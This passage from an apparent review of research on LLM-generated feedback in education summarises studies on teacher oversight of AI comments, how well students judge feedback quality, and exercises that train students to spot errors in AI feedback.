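A university instructor also wanted control over the criteria. *LLM-generated Feedback in Real Classes and Beyond* (Jia, Cui et al., 2024) reports an interview with the instructor of a graduate programming course, held after an older model had commented on students' project reports. He wanted to adjust the tone and focus of the comments to suit the aims of the course, and thought it too risky to send them directly to students. He preferred to use them as first drafts, which reduced the effort of writing his own. Some of the Norwegian teachers worried that seeing the model's interpretation first might shape their own.

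Software can save time without judging any work. *Can automation make feedback feel more human?* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) describes interviews about an economics module at King's College London that had more than 700 students and 15 graduate teaching assistants. The markers judged the answers and used comments from a shared bank, and an Excel program assembled these comments into a document for each student. Students found the feedback personal because it was specific to their answers, although the markers knew how much of it was standard text. The interviews suggest that students can accept standard wording when a person has read their work. The system contained no language model, so the interviews don't show whether students would trust a model's judgement.

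In *'They want You to Read Their Work'*, Doyle, Nash and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 teachers who had tried an AI feedback tool and held focus groups with nine secondary students. The teachers thought such tools could save time and make feedback less subjective. The students wanted teachers to read their work, and a teacher who checks only the wording of the AI's draft feedback doesn't satisfy that wish.

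### Students as checkers

If teachers have too little time to check every comment, students could do some of the checking themselves. They would also practise judging the quality of work, which they need to be able to do when no teacher is around. How much they can catch depends on the fault, as the household answer shows:

| Fault in the comment | What the student needs to notice it |
|---|---|
| "You wrote that the median is higher." | Their own answer |
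| "Your reason is sound," and later, "your reason is mistaken." | Careful reading |
| "The mean is always higher than the median." | Enough statistics to think of a counterexample |
| "Excellent reasoning!" | The knowledge that the reasoning is wrong |
| A remark on spelling that ignores the mistaken reason | An idea of what a good comment would cover |

Missing advice is especially hard for students to notice. Students in the study by Jia and colleagues rated the comments 4.25 out of 5 for comprehensiveness and 3.89 for accuracy. The researchers warn that the comprehensiveness rating may be misleading, because students may not know everything the feedback should include.

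Nazaretsky, Gabbay and Käser (2026), in *Can students judge like experts?*, compared students' opinions of feedback with expert judgements. They used a rubric to rate 979 comments and found that the model's comments were about as good as people's. The ratings from 472 students depended largely on how credible they thought the provider was and much less on the comment's quality. Students who check comments this way would reject good advice from a model and accept bad advice from a teacher.

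Pyle and colleagues tried to teach students to check AI feedback more closely. At Bristol, 374 engineering students chose to receive AI feedback on a draft lab report. For each report, the researchers picked one or two criteria that the model had marked as met and told it to argue that they were not met. They warned students that the feedback contained planted errors, then gave groups of three about half an hour to review it. For each point, students decided whether they agreed, whether the model's reasoning didn't match the report, or whether the reasoning matched but the verdict was wrong.

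This is a sensible exercise, but the researchers didn't report how many planted errors the students found. Only 32 students answered the survey. Of the 23 who described the checking, four found the errors easy to spot and six were confused by contradictions. The planted errors were also all unfair criticisms, which students have more reason to question than undeserved praise.

Without such an exercise, students may check very little. Pyle and colleagues cite research suggesting that students can accept fluent but wrong comments uncritically, and that their revisions may stay superficial unless they get guidance and a chance to discuss the feedback. In the research reviews that Yu examined, students who were less aware of their own thinking were more likely to adopt AI feedback passively. Lower-intermediate language learners often found the feedback too complex or too generic to use.

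Weaker students are at a double disadvantage because they also receive more faulty comments. In Munich, 11% of comments on wrong answers were faulty, compared with 2.6% on correct ones. If students noticed 30% of the faulty comments on wrong answers and 70% of those on correct ones, unnoticed errors would remain in 7.7% and 0.8% of comments, respectively. With these invented detection rates, checking by students would raise the ratio between the two error rates from about four to ten.
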